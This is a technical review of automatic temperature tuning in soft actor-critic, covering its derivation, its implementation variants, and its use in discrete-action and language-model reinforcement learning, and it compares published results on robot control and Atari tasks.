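# Automatic entropy-temperature tuning from soft actor-critic, applied to token-level language policies

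## What the temperature controls and why it is hard to set by hand

Soft actor-critic is a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a policy to collect reward while acting as randomly as it can. The temperature α sets how much randomness is worth in units of reward. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced the algorithm for simulated robots and left α for the user to choose. A follow-up, *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018), added a rule that adjusts α during training to keep the policy's average randomness near a chosen value. When language models are trained with reinforcement learning, their outputs tend to become less varied early in training. A common remedy is to add a term to the objective that rewards randomness, and the weight on that term must also be chosen.

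### Policy, return and entropy

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state at each step, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. The policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action a in state s. The return is the sum of rewards from some step onwards, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The goal of ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

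Entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability in a given state:

H(π(·|s)) = −Σₐ π(a|s) ln π(a|s)

Entropy is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. It is 0 when one action is certain and ln N when N actions are equally likely. Its exponential, exp(H), is the perplexity, which can be read as the effective number of choices. A fair coin has an entropy of 0.69 nats and a perplexity of 2, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.33 nats and a perplexity of 1.38. For continuous actions, such as motor commands, an integral replaces the sum and the entropy can be negative.

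### The maximum-entropy objective

Soft actor-critic adds the entropy to the reward at every step:

J(π) = Σₜ E[ r(sₜ, aₜ) + α H(π(·|sₜ)) ]

As α goes to zero, this becomes the ordinary objective. When α is larger, the optimal policy keeps some probability on every action that is nearly as good as the best one, and gives equally good actions equal probability.

A single decision shows exactly what α does. Let Q(a) be the value of action a. The task is to choose probabilities that maximise Σₐ π(a)[Q(a) − α ln π(a)] while adding up to 1. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, solves this with a Lagrange multiplier λ for the constraint. Setting the derivative with respect to π(a) to zero gives

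Q(a) − α(1 + ln π(a)) − λ = 0

and therefore ln π(a) = Q(a)/α plus a constant that is the same for all actions. Hence

π(a) ∝ exp(Q(a)/α)

For any two actions, the logarithm of their odds is the gap between their values divided by α. Nothing else about the values matters.

In tasks with many steps, the value of an action includes what follows it. Soft actor-critic therefore trains a critic alongside the policy, which is called the actor. Both are neural networks. The critic estimates the soft Q-function, which is the future reward plus the weighted future entropy after a given action in a given state. A replay buffer stores the state, action, reward and next state from each past step. Each update draws a batch from the buffer and moves the critic towards r + γ[Q(s′, a′) − α ln π(a′|s′)], where s′ is the next state and a′ is a new action sampled from the current policy. It then moves the actor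 towards a distribution proportional to exp(Q/α). These updates are off-policy because the stored steps come from earlier versions of the policy. Since α enters both updates, it affects the critic's estimates as well as how strongly the actor favours actions with high Q. The critic gives a state with many good actions a higher value than an equally rewarding state with only one.

### How the right value depends on the rewards

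In ordinary reinforcement learning, multiplying every reward by ten leaves the best policy as it was. Under the maximum-entropy objective the best policy changes. Take one decision between two actions and apply the formula:

| Rewards of the two actions | α | Probability of the better action | Entropy (nats) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.79 |
| 10 and 0 | 1 | 0.99995 | 0.0005 | 1.0005 |
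| 10 and 0 | 10 | 0.731 | 0.582 | 1.79 |
| 0.1 and 0 | 1 | 0.525 | 0.692 | 2.00 |

With α at 1, multiplying the rewards by ten lowers the probability of choosing the worse action from about one in four to one in 22,000. Raising α to 10 restores the original policy exactly. If the original rewards are instead divided by ten and α stays at 1, the two actions become almost equally likely.

Haarnoja and colleagues saw both failures when they varied the reward scale on Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. Dividing all rewards by α has the same effect as weighting the entropy by α, so varying the reward scale also varied the effective temperature. With small rewards, the policy stayed almost uniform and failed to exploit the reward signal. With large rewards, it learned quickly at first, then became almost deterministic and settled on a poor solution. They found that reward scale was the only setting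 they had to tune, but they had to tune it separately for each environment.

Even a well-chosen α may not stay right for a whole run. In the follow-up paper, Haarnoja and colleagues explain that the size of the rewards depends on the policy, which improves during training, so the entropy that a constant α produces can drift unpredictably. If the gap between the critic's estimates for two actions grew from 0.1 to 10 over a run, a constant α of 1 would move the policy from the last row of the table to the second. Forcing the same entropy in every state wouldn't solve the problem, because a policy should explore where the best action is unclear and choose it consistently where it is obvious. They therefore constrain only the average entropy and adjust α with gradient steps to maintain it.

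### Text generation as a series of decisions

A language model writes one token at a time, each a word or a piece of a word from a fixed vocabulary. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) maps this onto the terms above. The state is the prompt plus the tokens so far, an action is the next token, the policy is the model itself, and an episode is one full response. The next state is always the old text with the new token added, so all the randomness comes from the policy. For a walking robot, slips and uneven ground add randomness too.

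Reward is usually sparse. Every intermediate token earns zero, and the last token receives a score, such as 1 if a checker accepts the final answer to a mathematics problem and 0 if not. The discount factor is commonly 1.

Token entropy is the entropy of the next-token distribution at one position, and published values are usually averages over positions. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) lists values of 0.118 and 0.023 nats, or perplexities of 1.13 and 1.02, for two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model, after reinforcement learning. Such an average can hide large differences between positions. A model that was certain at nineteen positions out of twenty and split its probability evenly among ten tokens at the twentieth would average 0.115 nats.

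Papers also differ on whether to sum token entropies or average them. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, sum over the whole response, while *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* (2026) divides by its length. For a response of 4,000 tokens at 0.118 nats each, a weight of 0.01 on the sum adds 4.7 units of reward, several times the reward for a correct answer. The same weight on the average adds about 0.001. A coefficient copied from one codebase to another can therefore be wrong by a factor of thousands. Response length may also matter in practice. *TRE* (2026) reports that a mild entropy term helped when the maximum response was short but did harm as the limit grew, in both domains it covered.

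### PPO, GRPO and the place of the entropy term

Two methods other than soft actor-critic dominate current language-model training. The older is Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017). It samples from the current policy, estimates each action's advantage (how much better the action turned out than the critic expected) and takes several gradient steps on the same samples. To discourage large changes, it clips the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one in the training objective, typically to between 0.8 and 1.2. This removes the incentive to push the ratio outside that range but, as *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) points out, does not prevent the ratio from leaving it.

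PPO maximises the clipped term, minus c₁ times the critic's error, plus an optional bonus of c₂ times the policy's entropy at the sampled states. The coefficient c₂, which papers on language models usually call the entropy coefficient, corresponds to α but has a narrower effect than α has in soft actor-critic. In this form PPO's advantages contain no future entropy, so the bonus flattens the distribution at the states the policy visits but does not reward the policy for reaching states with many good options.

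*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) to eliminate the critic. For a language model, the critic is typically another network of comparable size, and it is hard to train when the reward arrives only on the last token. GRPO instead samples a group of responses to the same prompt, 64 in the original experiments. The advantage of a response is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation, and every token in the response receives the same advantage. The rest is close to PPO. The original GRPO objective has a clipped term and a penalty for diverging from a reference model, but no entropy term. Hu and colleagues add a weighted entropy term to get the entropy-regularised version.

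Dividing by the standard deviation removes part of the scale problem, since multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the advantages unchanged, but the drift during training remains. Suppose rewards are 0 or 1 and half of the 64 responses are correct. Each correct response then has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. When 63 are correct, each has an advantage of about +0.13 and the single wrong one has about −7.9. When all 64 are correct, every advantage is zero, so the reward contributes no gradient to offset an entropy bonus of constant weight.

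*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioner's account of training language models, reports two ways that training failed with a constant entropy bonus. When the coefficient was low, entropy fell towards zero and learning stalled (entropy collapse). When it was high, probability spread over meaningless tokens and the text became incoherent (entropy explosion). The account attributes this to changes in the strength of the pressure towards collapse, which it says leave no workable constant in between. One project's experience cannot establish that no such value exists, but Hu and colleagues also found that a small weight barely produced exploration and a weight of 0.05 destabilised training.

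### Sampling temperature and the KL penalty

Two other settings also change how spread out a model's outputs are, and it is easy to mistake them for α.

Sampling temperature is the number T by which software divides the logits, the model's raw scores for each token, when it generates text. The resulting probabilities are proportional to exp(logit/T), which has the same form as exp(Q/α). But α changes the model's weights through the training objective, while T only changes how tokens are sampled. Users can therefore raise T on a finished model, though *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) notes that this risks producing nonsensical tokens. The two interact during training because the training samples are generated at some value of T. For REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient method, *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off* states a theorem that sampling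 above T = 1 raises policy entropy in relative terms and sampling below 1 lowers it.

The KL penalty discourages the policy from moving away from a reference model, usually the model from before reinforcement learning. KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. PPO pipelines for language models commonly subtract the penalty from the reward at each token, while GRPO includes it directly in the loss, with a weight β of 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. Hu and colleagues instead use β for the entropy weight.

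Murphy derives the best policy under this penalty, which gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times exp(R/β), where R is the response's reward. Unlike exp(Q/α), this includes the reference probability. An entropy bonus is a special case of the KL penalty, because if the reference gave all N tokens equal probability, the KL divergence would equal ln N − H, and penalising it would be the same as rewarding entropy. A KL penalty therefore pulls the policy back towards fluent text, whereas an entropy bonus pulls it equally towards every token in the vocabulary, including the great majority that make no sense at that point.

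Like α, a KL weight has to suit the task and the stage of training. Schulman and colleagues described this problem for a different KL penalty, which penalises divergence from the policy before the latest update. They tested a version that halved or doubled the penalty's weight, β, to keep the divergence near a target. On seven simulated robot tasks, this adaptive version's best normalised score was 0.74, compared with 0.82 for clipping.

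In principle, a large enough penalty for diverging from the reference model can also prevent entropy collapse, as *Restoring Exploration after Post-Training* (2026) observes, because it holds the policy near a starting point whose entropy is still high. But the penalty also restricts how far the model can move from that point, so some recipes for reasoning models drop it. *AgentMath* (2025), following a GRPO variant called DAPO, omits the penalty to encourage exploration and loosens the upper clipping bound so that unlikely tokens can gain probability faster. Its objective has no entropy term either.

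## Deriving and implementing the temperature update

Haarnoja and colleagues let the user choose how random the policy must be, and α becomes whatever price produces that much randomness. For an episode with steps 0 to T, their problem is to

maximise E[ Σₜ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to E[ −ln π(aₜ|sₜ) ] ≥ H_target for every t

The constraint sets a minimum entropy but no maximum. When the agent observes the full state, some deterministic policy earns the highest possible return, so a policy trained only for return tends to become as deterministic as the constraint permits. Haarnoja and colleagues therefore expected the entropy to end up at the minimum.

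### Why the constraint covers the average over states

The expectation in the constraint is taken over both the states the policy reaches at step t and its actions, so the policy can be nearly deterministic in one state if its entropy is high enough in another to compensate.

Suppose a policy visits two states equally often and chooses between two actions in each. The rewards of the two actions differ by 0.1 in the first state and by 2 in the second. With α at 0.5, the policy picks the better action 55 percent of the time in the first state and 98 percent of the time in the second. The entropies are 0.69 and 0.09 nats, which average 0.39. Compared with always picking the better action, this randomness lowers the average reward by about 0.04 per decision. If the constraint required 0.39 nats in each state, the policy would have to pick the worse action 13 percent of the time in both. The average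 entropy would be the same, but the reduction in reward would rise to 0.14, almost all of it from mistakes in the second state.

### From the constraint to a loss for α

The policy at step t affects only the rewards from t onwards, so Haarnoja and colleagues solve for the last step first and work backwards. At step T nothing follows, and the Lagrangian is

L(π, α_T) = E[ r(s_T, a_T) ] + α_T ( E[ −ln π(a_T|s_T) ] − H_target )

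The nonnegative multiplier α_T is the dual variable. The dual problem is to maximise L over policies for each α_T, then choose the α_T that minimises this maximum. Swapping the order of the maximum and the minimum leaves the optimal value unchanged, because expected reward is linear in the action probabilities, entropy is concave in them, and some policy has entropy above the target.

For a fixed α_T, the term −α_T H_target is a constant, so the best policy is the familiar one, proportional to exp(r/α_T). In a single state, substituting it back gives a function of α alone:

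g(α) = α ln Σₐ exp(r(a)/α) − α H_target

The derivative of g is the entropy of that policy minus the target. Since this entropy rises with α, g is convex and reaches its minimum where the entropy equals the target. In the earlier example of two actions, a target of 0.582 nats gives α = 1 when the rewards are 1 and 0, and α = 10 when they are 10 and 0. With two actions, a target above ln 2 (0.693 nats) has no solution, and α would grow without limit.

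At step T−1 the problem has the same form, with the soft Q-function in place of the reward:

Q(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) = r(s_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) + E[ Q(s_T, a_T) − α_T ln π(a_T|s_T) ]

Repeating this back to step 0 yields a policy and a temperature for every step. The practical algorithm keeps a single policy and a single α, and trains α on the loss

J(α) = E[ −α ln π(a|s) − α H_target ]

The gradient of J with respect to α is the policy's entropy minus the target. Gradient descent with learning rate λ therefore gives the dual update:

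α ← α − λ (entropy − H_target)

α rises when entropy is below the target, so the next policy updates favour randomness more strongly, and it falls when entropy is above the target. With the policy held fixed, J is linear in α and has no minimum, so the update settles only because the policy changes in response to α.

### The algorithm in order

Haarnoja and colleagues use two critics and take the lower of their two estimates, which counteracts a tendency to overestimate. Each critic also has a target network, a copy that follows it slowly and keeps the training targets steady. One pass through the algorithm goes as follows:

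1. Sample an action from the current policy, carry it out, and store the result in the replay buffer.
2. Draw a batch from the buffer, 256 steps in the original experiments.
3. Sample a new action at each next state and move both critics towards the reward plus the discounted value of that state, entropy bonus included, using the lower estimate of the two target networks.
4. Sample new actions at the batch's states and update the policy to reduce α ln π(a|s) − Q(s, a), where Q is the lower estimate of the two critics.
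5. Update α with the gradient of J(α), using the log-probabilities of actions sampled from the current policy.
6. Move each target network 0.5 percent of the way towards its critic.

*Source code for stable_baselines3.sac.sac*, from the open-source reinforcement-learning library Stable-Baselines3, updates α before the critic and policy. It reads α before updating it and uses that old value for the rest of the pass, so the new α takes effect only on the next pass.

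The α update adds almost no computation because it uses log-probabilities that the policy update already needs. It also doesn't require a closed-form expression for the entropy. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that it therefore works with policies that lack one, such as normalizing flows, which can represent several separate clusters of good actions.

The temperature is harder to tune for diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise, because their entropy is intractable. *Scalable Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Policies via Adjoint Matching* (2026) applies the same dual update to a lower bound on the entropy. If the bound meets the target, the true entropy does too, though the policy may be more random than the user intended.

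### Optimising α or its logarithm

The original algorithm updates α itself, and a large enough step can make it negative, which would reward the policy for being deterministic. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook-style survey, notes that implementations often optimise log α instead, because α = exp(log α) is always positive.

The logarithmic form has two versions. One keeps the loss J and differentiates it with respect to log α, which multiplies the gradient by α. The other, which Stable-Baselines3 uses, replaces α with log α in the loss, so the gradient is the entropy gap. The table shows a single step of plain gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.0003, when entropy is one nat below the target.

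| Quantity updated | Gradient | Increase in α from 1 | Increase in α from 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | gap | 0.03% | 3% |
| log α, with α in the loss | α × gap | 0.03% | 0.0003% |
| log α, with log α in the loss | gap | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Kobayashi (2023), in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint*, applies the gradient for α directly to log α because keeping α in the loss makes recovery very slow once α is small.

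In practice most of this difference disappears, because soft actor-critic normally uses the Adam optimiser, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. If entropy stays on one side of the target, and the gap is large compared with the noise between batches, every step is close to the learning rate itself, so a gap of 0.5 nats moves log α about as fast as a gap of 5 nats. At 0.0003 per step, log α moves by 3 in 10,000 steps, which changes α by a factor of e³, or about 20. The extra factor of α in the second version largely cancels, since it scales both the gradient and the estimate of its typical size.

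If Adam updated α directly at the same learning rate, it would change α by 0.0003 per step, regardless of α's current value. α would fall from 1 to zero in about 3,300 steps.

The starting value therefore matters in short runs. Stable-Baselines3 starts α at 1 by default, but users can set another value. Lowering α from 1 to 0.05 takes about 10,000 updates, a negligible part of a run with millions of them. In a run of 1,000 updates, α could rise by at most about 35 percent.

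### Floors and caps on α

Some recent implementations limit the range of α. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (Chin, Venkateshkumar and Zhang, 2026) trains a simulated underwater robot to follow a pipeline and keeps α at or above 0.018, so that it can decay but not vanish. While α is at this floor, the policy is still rewarded for entropy even if its entropy is above the target. A floor also shortens recovery from a low α, since at a learning rate of 0.0003, Adam would need about 17,000 steps to raise α from 0.0001 to 0.018.

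*Fixed-point neural samplers on discrete spaces* (2026) keeps the temperature α between 10⁻⁸ and 1, and allows it only to decrease once it reaches 1. Without this rule, log α would keep rising while the target was out of reach, and would then have to come back down before the pressure towards randomness eased. Engineers call this problem wind-up, and it also occurs in feedback controllers.

Both limits are in units of reward, so they bring back some of the dependence on reward scale that the target removes. For example, Chin and colleagues multiply the reward by 0.1 when they train the critic. Without that factor, a floor of 0.018 would be ten times weaker relative to the rewards.

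### The default target

The appendix to Haarnoja and colleagues' paper lists the target entropy as −dim(A), the negative of the number of action dimensions. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with six motor commands, the target is −6. Stable-Baselines3 computes the same value automatically.

A negative target makes sense because the actions are continuous. A uniform distribution over an interval of width w has an entropy of ln w, which is negative when w is less than 1. For one action between −1 and 1, the highest possible entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A target of −1 nat equals the entropy of a uniform distribution about 0.37 wide, which covers 18 percent of the range. A normal distribution with the same entropy has a standard deviation of about 0.09. The entropies of independent dimensions add up, so a target of −6 for six joint commands averages −1 nat per command, and the policy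 can still vary one joint widely while holding another almost still.

The entropy value depends on the units of the action. Humanoid, a simulated two-legged robot, has 17 commands that run from −0.4 to 0.4. If the software computes entropy in those units, a width of 0.37 covers 46 percent of each range. If the commands were rescaled to run from −1 to 1 and the target stayed at −17, the policy would be considerably more precise.

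Haarnoja and colleagues do not derive the default target entropy, and some users choose other values. Chin and colleagues set the target to −1.8 for a robot with eight thrusters, where the default would be −8. Their target averages −0.225 nats per thruster, which is the entropy of a uniform distribution over 40 percent of the thruster's range.

Other 2026 work specifies a standard deviation, which is easier to picture. *SCQ* (2026) starts from a standard deviation of 0.1, close to the 0.09 that the usual default implies, and converts it to a target for its own bounded measure of entropy. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* (2026) compares standard deviations directly with their target and describes this as more consistent across tasks. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), the target falls during training, so the policy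 becomes less random.

None of these values applies to discrete actions, whose entropy is never negative. However, the documentation for Ray's RLlib library gives an automatic target of −2 for a choice between two actions.

### Automatic tuning against a tuned constant

To test the rule, Haarnoja and colleagues compared two versions of soft actor-critic on simulated robots. One used a constant α tuned separately for each robot, and the other adjusted α automatically with the −dim(A) target. They trained each version five times per task and measured the return every 1,000 steps. The automatic version worked well on every task, and they concluded that it effectively removes the need to tune α. They published the comparison as learning curves, without a table of final scores, so small differences between the versions are hard to judge.

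Wang and Ni (2020), in *Meta-SAC*, repeated the comparison on four tasks with five runs each, as a baseline for their own method. The best constant α was 0.2 for Ant, Hopper and Walker2d and 0.05 for Humanoid. On the first three tasks, their method did about as well as automatic tuning and slightly worse than the tuned constant. This suggests that searching over constants can still slightly outperform automatic tuning. Such a search is practical in simulation but slow on hardware. Haarnoja and colleagues needed about two hours to teach a real four-legged robot to walk, and every extra value of α would mean another run.

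Wang and Ni also plotted α during training. Under the automatic rule, it changed only mildly and levelled off early. On these tasks, the rule therefore helped mainly by finding a reasonable constant, and less by continuing to adjust α as the policy improved.

### Where the algorithm departs from the derivation

The derivation gives each time step its own temperature, α, and finds the best policy for each α before changing it. The algorithm instead uses one temperature for the whole task and takes only one gradient step on the policy each time. Haarnoja and colleagues note that such shortcuts can converge when the problem is convex, which it isn't for neural networks, and they justify the method by its results. Wang and Ni's objections include the lack of convexity and the single temperature.

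Another gap is that the constraint averages entropy over the states the current policy visits, while the α update uses states from the replay buffer, many of which an older policy reached. The update samples new actions from the current policy, so the log-probabilities are up to date, but the average can include states the agent no longer visits.

*Regularization of Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms with Automatic Temperature Adjustment* (You, 2023) reworks the backward recursion and finds a term missing from the soft Q-function. Each step of the Lagrangian contains α(entropy − H_target), but the critic's target includes only α times the entropy, so the paper proposes subtracting α H_target as well. The criticism of the derivation is fair, since the recursion printed in the original soft actor-critic paper gives this constant inconsistent signs.

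You argues, less convincingly, that leaving out the term distorts the Q-values and makes the policy too sharp or too flat. In a task that never ends, the missing term shifts every Q-value by the same amount, about 119 with α at 0.2, a target of −6 and a discount factor of 0.99. This shift doesn't affect the policy, which depends only on the differences between the actions' Q-values. You's evidence is an example on Pendulum, a simple balancing task, with one random seed.

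The term can matter when the agent's behaviour determines how long an episode lasts. Many of the simulated robots end an episode by falling over. When entropy is at a target of −6 and α is 0.2, the entropy term subtracts 1.2 from the agent's reward for every further step it stays upright. A positive target instead rewards the agent for prolonging the episode. The shift also changes whenever α does, and the critic has to relearn it. *Efficient On-policy Visual-RL via Stochastic Decoupled Policy Gradient* avoids both effects by defining the entropy reward to be zero at the target.

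### A lower limit that acts as a set point

The constraint requires entropy to be at least H_target, but the update pushes it towards H_target from both sides. Kobayashi measured entropy on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant in two physics simulators, with 24 training runs for each combination of task and method. Under the standard rule, it stayed close to −dim(A) throughout. Kobayashi concludes that the implementation enforces an equality and no longer maximises entropy.

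The constrained problem maximizes return, and entropy above the minimum usually lowers return, so the correct solution has entropy at the minimum, as Haarnoja and colleagues expected. The problem no longer includes the original aim of acting as randomly as possible, so a user who wants a more random policy has to raise the target. *SCQ* now writes the condition explicitly as an equality.

Kobayashi's alternative lets the target vary by state. A second network outputs a non-negative slack Δ(s), and the α update uses H_target + Δ(s) in place of H_target. When the policy's entropy is far from this new target, training moves Δ towards the actual gap. When the two are close, training shrinks Δ to test whether the policy can manage with less entropy.

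Entropy did rise above the limit, with mixed effects on return. In one of the simulators, returns improved on Hopper and Ant, but the extra randomness lowered them on HalfCheetah. The advantage was clearer when Kobayashi replaced 5 or 20 percent of the trained policies' actions with noise, a test on which the standard version did worse overall. On a real robot arm that a person pushed around, which had not happened during training, the mean return was 19.5 with the slack and 6.6 without it. The standard deviations were 51 and 72, so this result is weak evidence.

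### Whether a target is easier to choose than α

Wang and Ni mainly object that the rule replaces one hyperparameter with another. Nobody had shown where the target entropy of −dim(A) came from or whether it suited every task. Their method, Meta-SAC, has no target entropy. It updates the policy with the current α, then uses the critic to estimate the value of the updated policy's average action in the states where episodes begin. By differentiating through the policy update, it adjusts α in the direction that would have raised this estimate.

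On Humanoid, the hardest of the four tasks, Meta-SAC's final return was 10 percent higher than the other methods'. Its α started high and fell almost to zero, whereas the standard rule kept α near a plateau. Keeping α small from the start did not reproduce the gain. In Wang and Ni's runs with a fixed α, the final return got worse as the value decreased from 0.05 towards 0.001, which suggests that the early randomness was necessary.

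The objection is correct, but the target entropy is easier to set than α because it does not have to change with the scale of the rewards. A user can also convert a target in nats into a physical quantity, such as a spread of 18 percent of a motor's range, and judge it before training. The user still can't tell from the target how much randomness a particular task can tolerate.

In *Mind Your Entropy*, Zhan, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose constraining the entropy of whole trajectories. They argue that every change in α under the standard rule alters the critic's training targets, which makes the values harder to learn. They also object that the rule accounts only for entropy in the current step, and not for the randomness that follows from it.

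Their remedy is to train one critic for future reward, Q_r, and another for future entropy, Q_e. Neither contains α. The policy then maximises

Q_r(s, a) + α[ −ln π(a|s) + Q_e(s, a) ]

and the α update compares the expression in brackets, the discounted entropy from the current step onwards, with a budget of ρH₀/(1 − γ). H₀ is the usual target for one step and ρ is a multiplier. Anyone implementing the method from the paper should check the sign of the printed loss for α, since minimising it as written would raise α when entropy was already over budget.

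The standard rule averages entropy over a batch, so Zhan and colleagues are inaccurate in describing it as imposing the same entropy in every state. In practice, the standard rule measures entropy in states from the buffer, while Q_e estimates it in the states the current policy is heading for. In a task that never ends, the two constraints would coincide if the buffer held exactly the mix of states that the policy visits in the long run.

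They added both changes to DSAC-T, a version of soft actor-critic whose critic predicts a distribution of returns. Over five runs per task, the return rose by 16 percent on Humanoid, 22 percent on Ant and 21 percent on Walker2d. On Humanoid they also added the changes one at a time:

| Version | Return on Humanoid |
|---|---|
| DSAC-T with the default target | 10,829 ± 243 |
| Target multiplied by 20 | 11,455 ± 404 |
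| Separate critics for reward and entropy | 11,786 ± 374 |
| Trajectory constraint (full method) | 12,542 ± 280 |

Changing the target alone produced more than a third of the total gain. Multiplying −17 by 20 gives −340 nats, or −20 per dimension, which would confine each motor command to a range about two billionths wide. A policy is unlikely to get that narrow, so its entropy would stay above the target and α would keep falling, much as it did in Meta-SAC. The default target thus appears to keep the policy on Humanoid random enough to hurt its final return.

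Zhan and colleagues also argue theoretically that a well-chosen budget raises the upper bound on achievable return, but a higher bound does not guarantee a higher return. Wang and Ni's objection also applies to their method, because ρ is itself a setting that depends on the task. They set ρ to 20 for Humanoid and Walker2d, whose robots fall easily when their actions are too random, and to 1 for the other six tasks.

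## Setting the target for small discrete action sets

In many video games, the player chooses one of a few joystick positions or buttons at each step. The policy gives each action a probability, so its entropy lies between 0 and ln|A|, where |A| is the number of actions. Soft actor-critic's default entropy target for continuous actions, −dim(A), is below that range. If the choice counts as one dimension, the target is −1, and every policy has higher entropy than that, even one that always takes the same action.

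The dual update keeps lowering α towards zero because entropy is always at least 1 nat above the target. This correctly solves the constrained problem, since a constraint that no policy can violate needs no weight. But it turns soft actor-critic into an ordinary actor-critic method with no reward for randomness. The target of −2 in RLlib's documentation would have the same effect.

### Exact sums in place of samples

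*Soft Actor-Critic for Discrete Action Settings* (Christodoulou, 2019) adapts the algorithm to discrete actions as SAC-Discrete. The losses for the critic, the policy and α keep their form, but SAC-Discrete changes how they are computed in five ways.

Two of the changes are to the networks. The critic takes only a state and outputs a value for every action, whereas the continuous version takes a state and an action and outputs one value. The policy network ends in a softmax and outputs action probabilities instead of the mean and covariance of a normal distribution.

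The other three changes replace samples with exact averages over the actions. The value of the next state, which the critic needs for its training target, becomes

V(s) = Σₐ π(a|s)[ Q(s, a) − α ln π(a|s) ]

The policy minimises the negative of the same sum in states from the replay buffer, and the loss for α becomes

J(α) = Σₐ π(a|s)[ −α ln π(a|s) − α H_target ]

averaged over the batch. With continuous actions, the program has to sample an action and write it as a mean plus scaled noise, so that gradients can pass through the sample. The exact sum makes this device unnecessary.

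Computing the entropy as an exact sum over all actions also removes action-sampling error from the α update. Suppose a policy picks one of nine actions 74 percent of the time and splits the rest equally among the other eight. Its entropy is 1.10 nats, but a single sampled action gives an estimate of 0.29 nats if it is the preferred one and 3.4 nats if it is any other. Averaged over a batch of 64 such states, the size Christodoulou used, the sampled estimate would still have a standard error of about 0.17 nats.

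### What 98 percent of the maximum demands

Christodoulou set the target to 0.98 ln|A|, or 98 percent of the highest possible entropy. The value appears in a table of hyperparameters with no reason given.

To see how strict it is, take a game with nine actions, where ln 9 is 2.197 nats and the target is 2.153. Suppose that every state looks alike, the preferred action has probability p and the other eight share the rest equally. The entropy is then

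H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/8)

Setting H to 2.153 gives p = 0.21, so the policy takes an action other than its most likely one almost four times out of five. Each of the other actions has a probability of about 10 percent. Dividing the remaining probability unequally among them would lower the entropy for the same p, so 21 percent is the highest probability the most likely action can have at this entropy.

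The constraint applies to entropy averaged over states, so a policy could choose with certainty in 2 percent of states if it acted uniformly at random in the other 98 percent, regardless of the number of actions. If a game needs precise choices in more than 2 percent of states, no good policy can meet the target.

### The first Atari results

Christodoulou chose 20 Atari games in advance and trained SAC-Discrete on each for five runs of 100,000 steps. He compared its scores with those of Rainbow, an algorithm that combines several improvements to deep Q-learning. Most of the Rainbow scores came from earlier work that had heavily tuned Rainbow's settings, while SAC-Discrete had no tuning. SAC-Discrete scored higher in 10 of the 20 games, with a median difference of −1 percent, and Christodoulou concluded that the two were roughly competitive.

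The individual scores are less encouraging. SAC-Discrete's scores differed from Rainbow's by −99 percent to +4,330 percent, but the largest gain, on Freeway, comes from an average of 4.4 points against 0.1. The standard deviation was 9.9, as it would be if one run scored about 22 points and four scored none. SAC-Discrete scored below an agent that acted at random in seven games, including Pong and Breakout, and Rainbow did so in three. Neither algorithm had learned much in many of the games after 100,000 steps, so an even split between them is weak evidence of whether the target was a good one.

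### Lowering the target as the policy learns

*Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) attributes SAC-Discrete's poor results to its constant entropy target. A high target makes α rise until the policy is close to random, while a low target makes α fall before the critic's estimates are reliable, so the policy commits to whichever action has the highest estimated value at the time. The gaps between the policy's logits then grow so large that further training barely changes the softmax probabilities, which makes a wrong choice hard to undo. A normal distribution over continuous actions is less prone to this problem because its mean sets the preferred action while its variance alone sets the entropy.

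Their method, Target Entropy Scheduled SAC (TES-SAC), starts with a target of ln|A| and lowers it each time the policy has settled there. At each step it does the following:

1. Compute the policy's average entropy over a batch of 256 states.
2. Update a moving average and a moving standard deviation of that entropy, which cover roughly the last 1,000 values.
3. If the moving average is within 0.01 nats of the target and the standard deviation is at most 0.05, add one to a counter.
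4. When the counter passes a set limit, multiply the target by 0.9 and start counting again.

Seven cuts bring the target below half the maximum, and 44 bring it below 1 percent. The paper's list of settings omits the counter's limit, so anyone reproducing the method has to choose one.

Xu and colleagues compared the schedule with constant targets of 0.98, 0.5 and 0.01 times ln|A| on 23 Atari games and LunarLander, a simple spacecraft-landing task. They ran each combination three times for a million steps. The table shows how often each target had the best average score, along with the scores on MsPacman, which has nine actions. The probabilities are again calculated as if every state looks alike.

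| Target, as a share of the maximum | Nats with nine actions | Highest probability of the preferred action | Best score, out of 24 | MsPacman score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2.153 | 21% | 5 | 253 ± 2 |
| 0.5 | 1.099 | 74% | 8 | 1,213 ± 98 |
| 0.01 | 0.022 | 99.8% | 3 | 1,316 ± 410 |
| Scheduled | falls from 2.197 | rises from 11% | 8 | 1,408 ± 39 |

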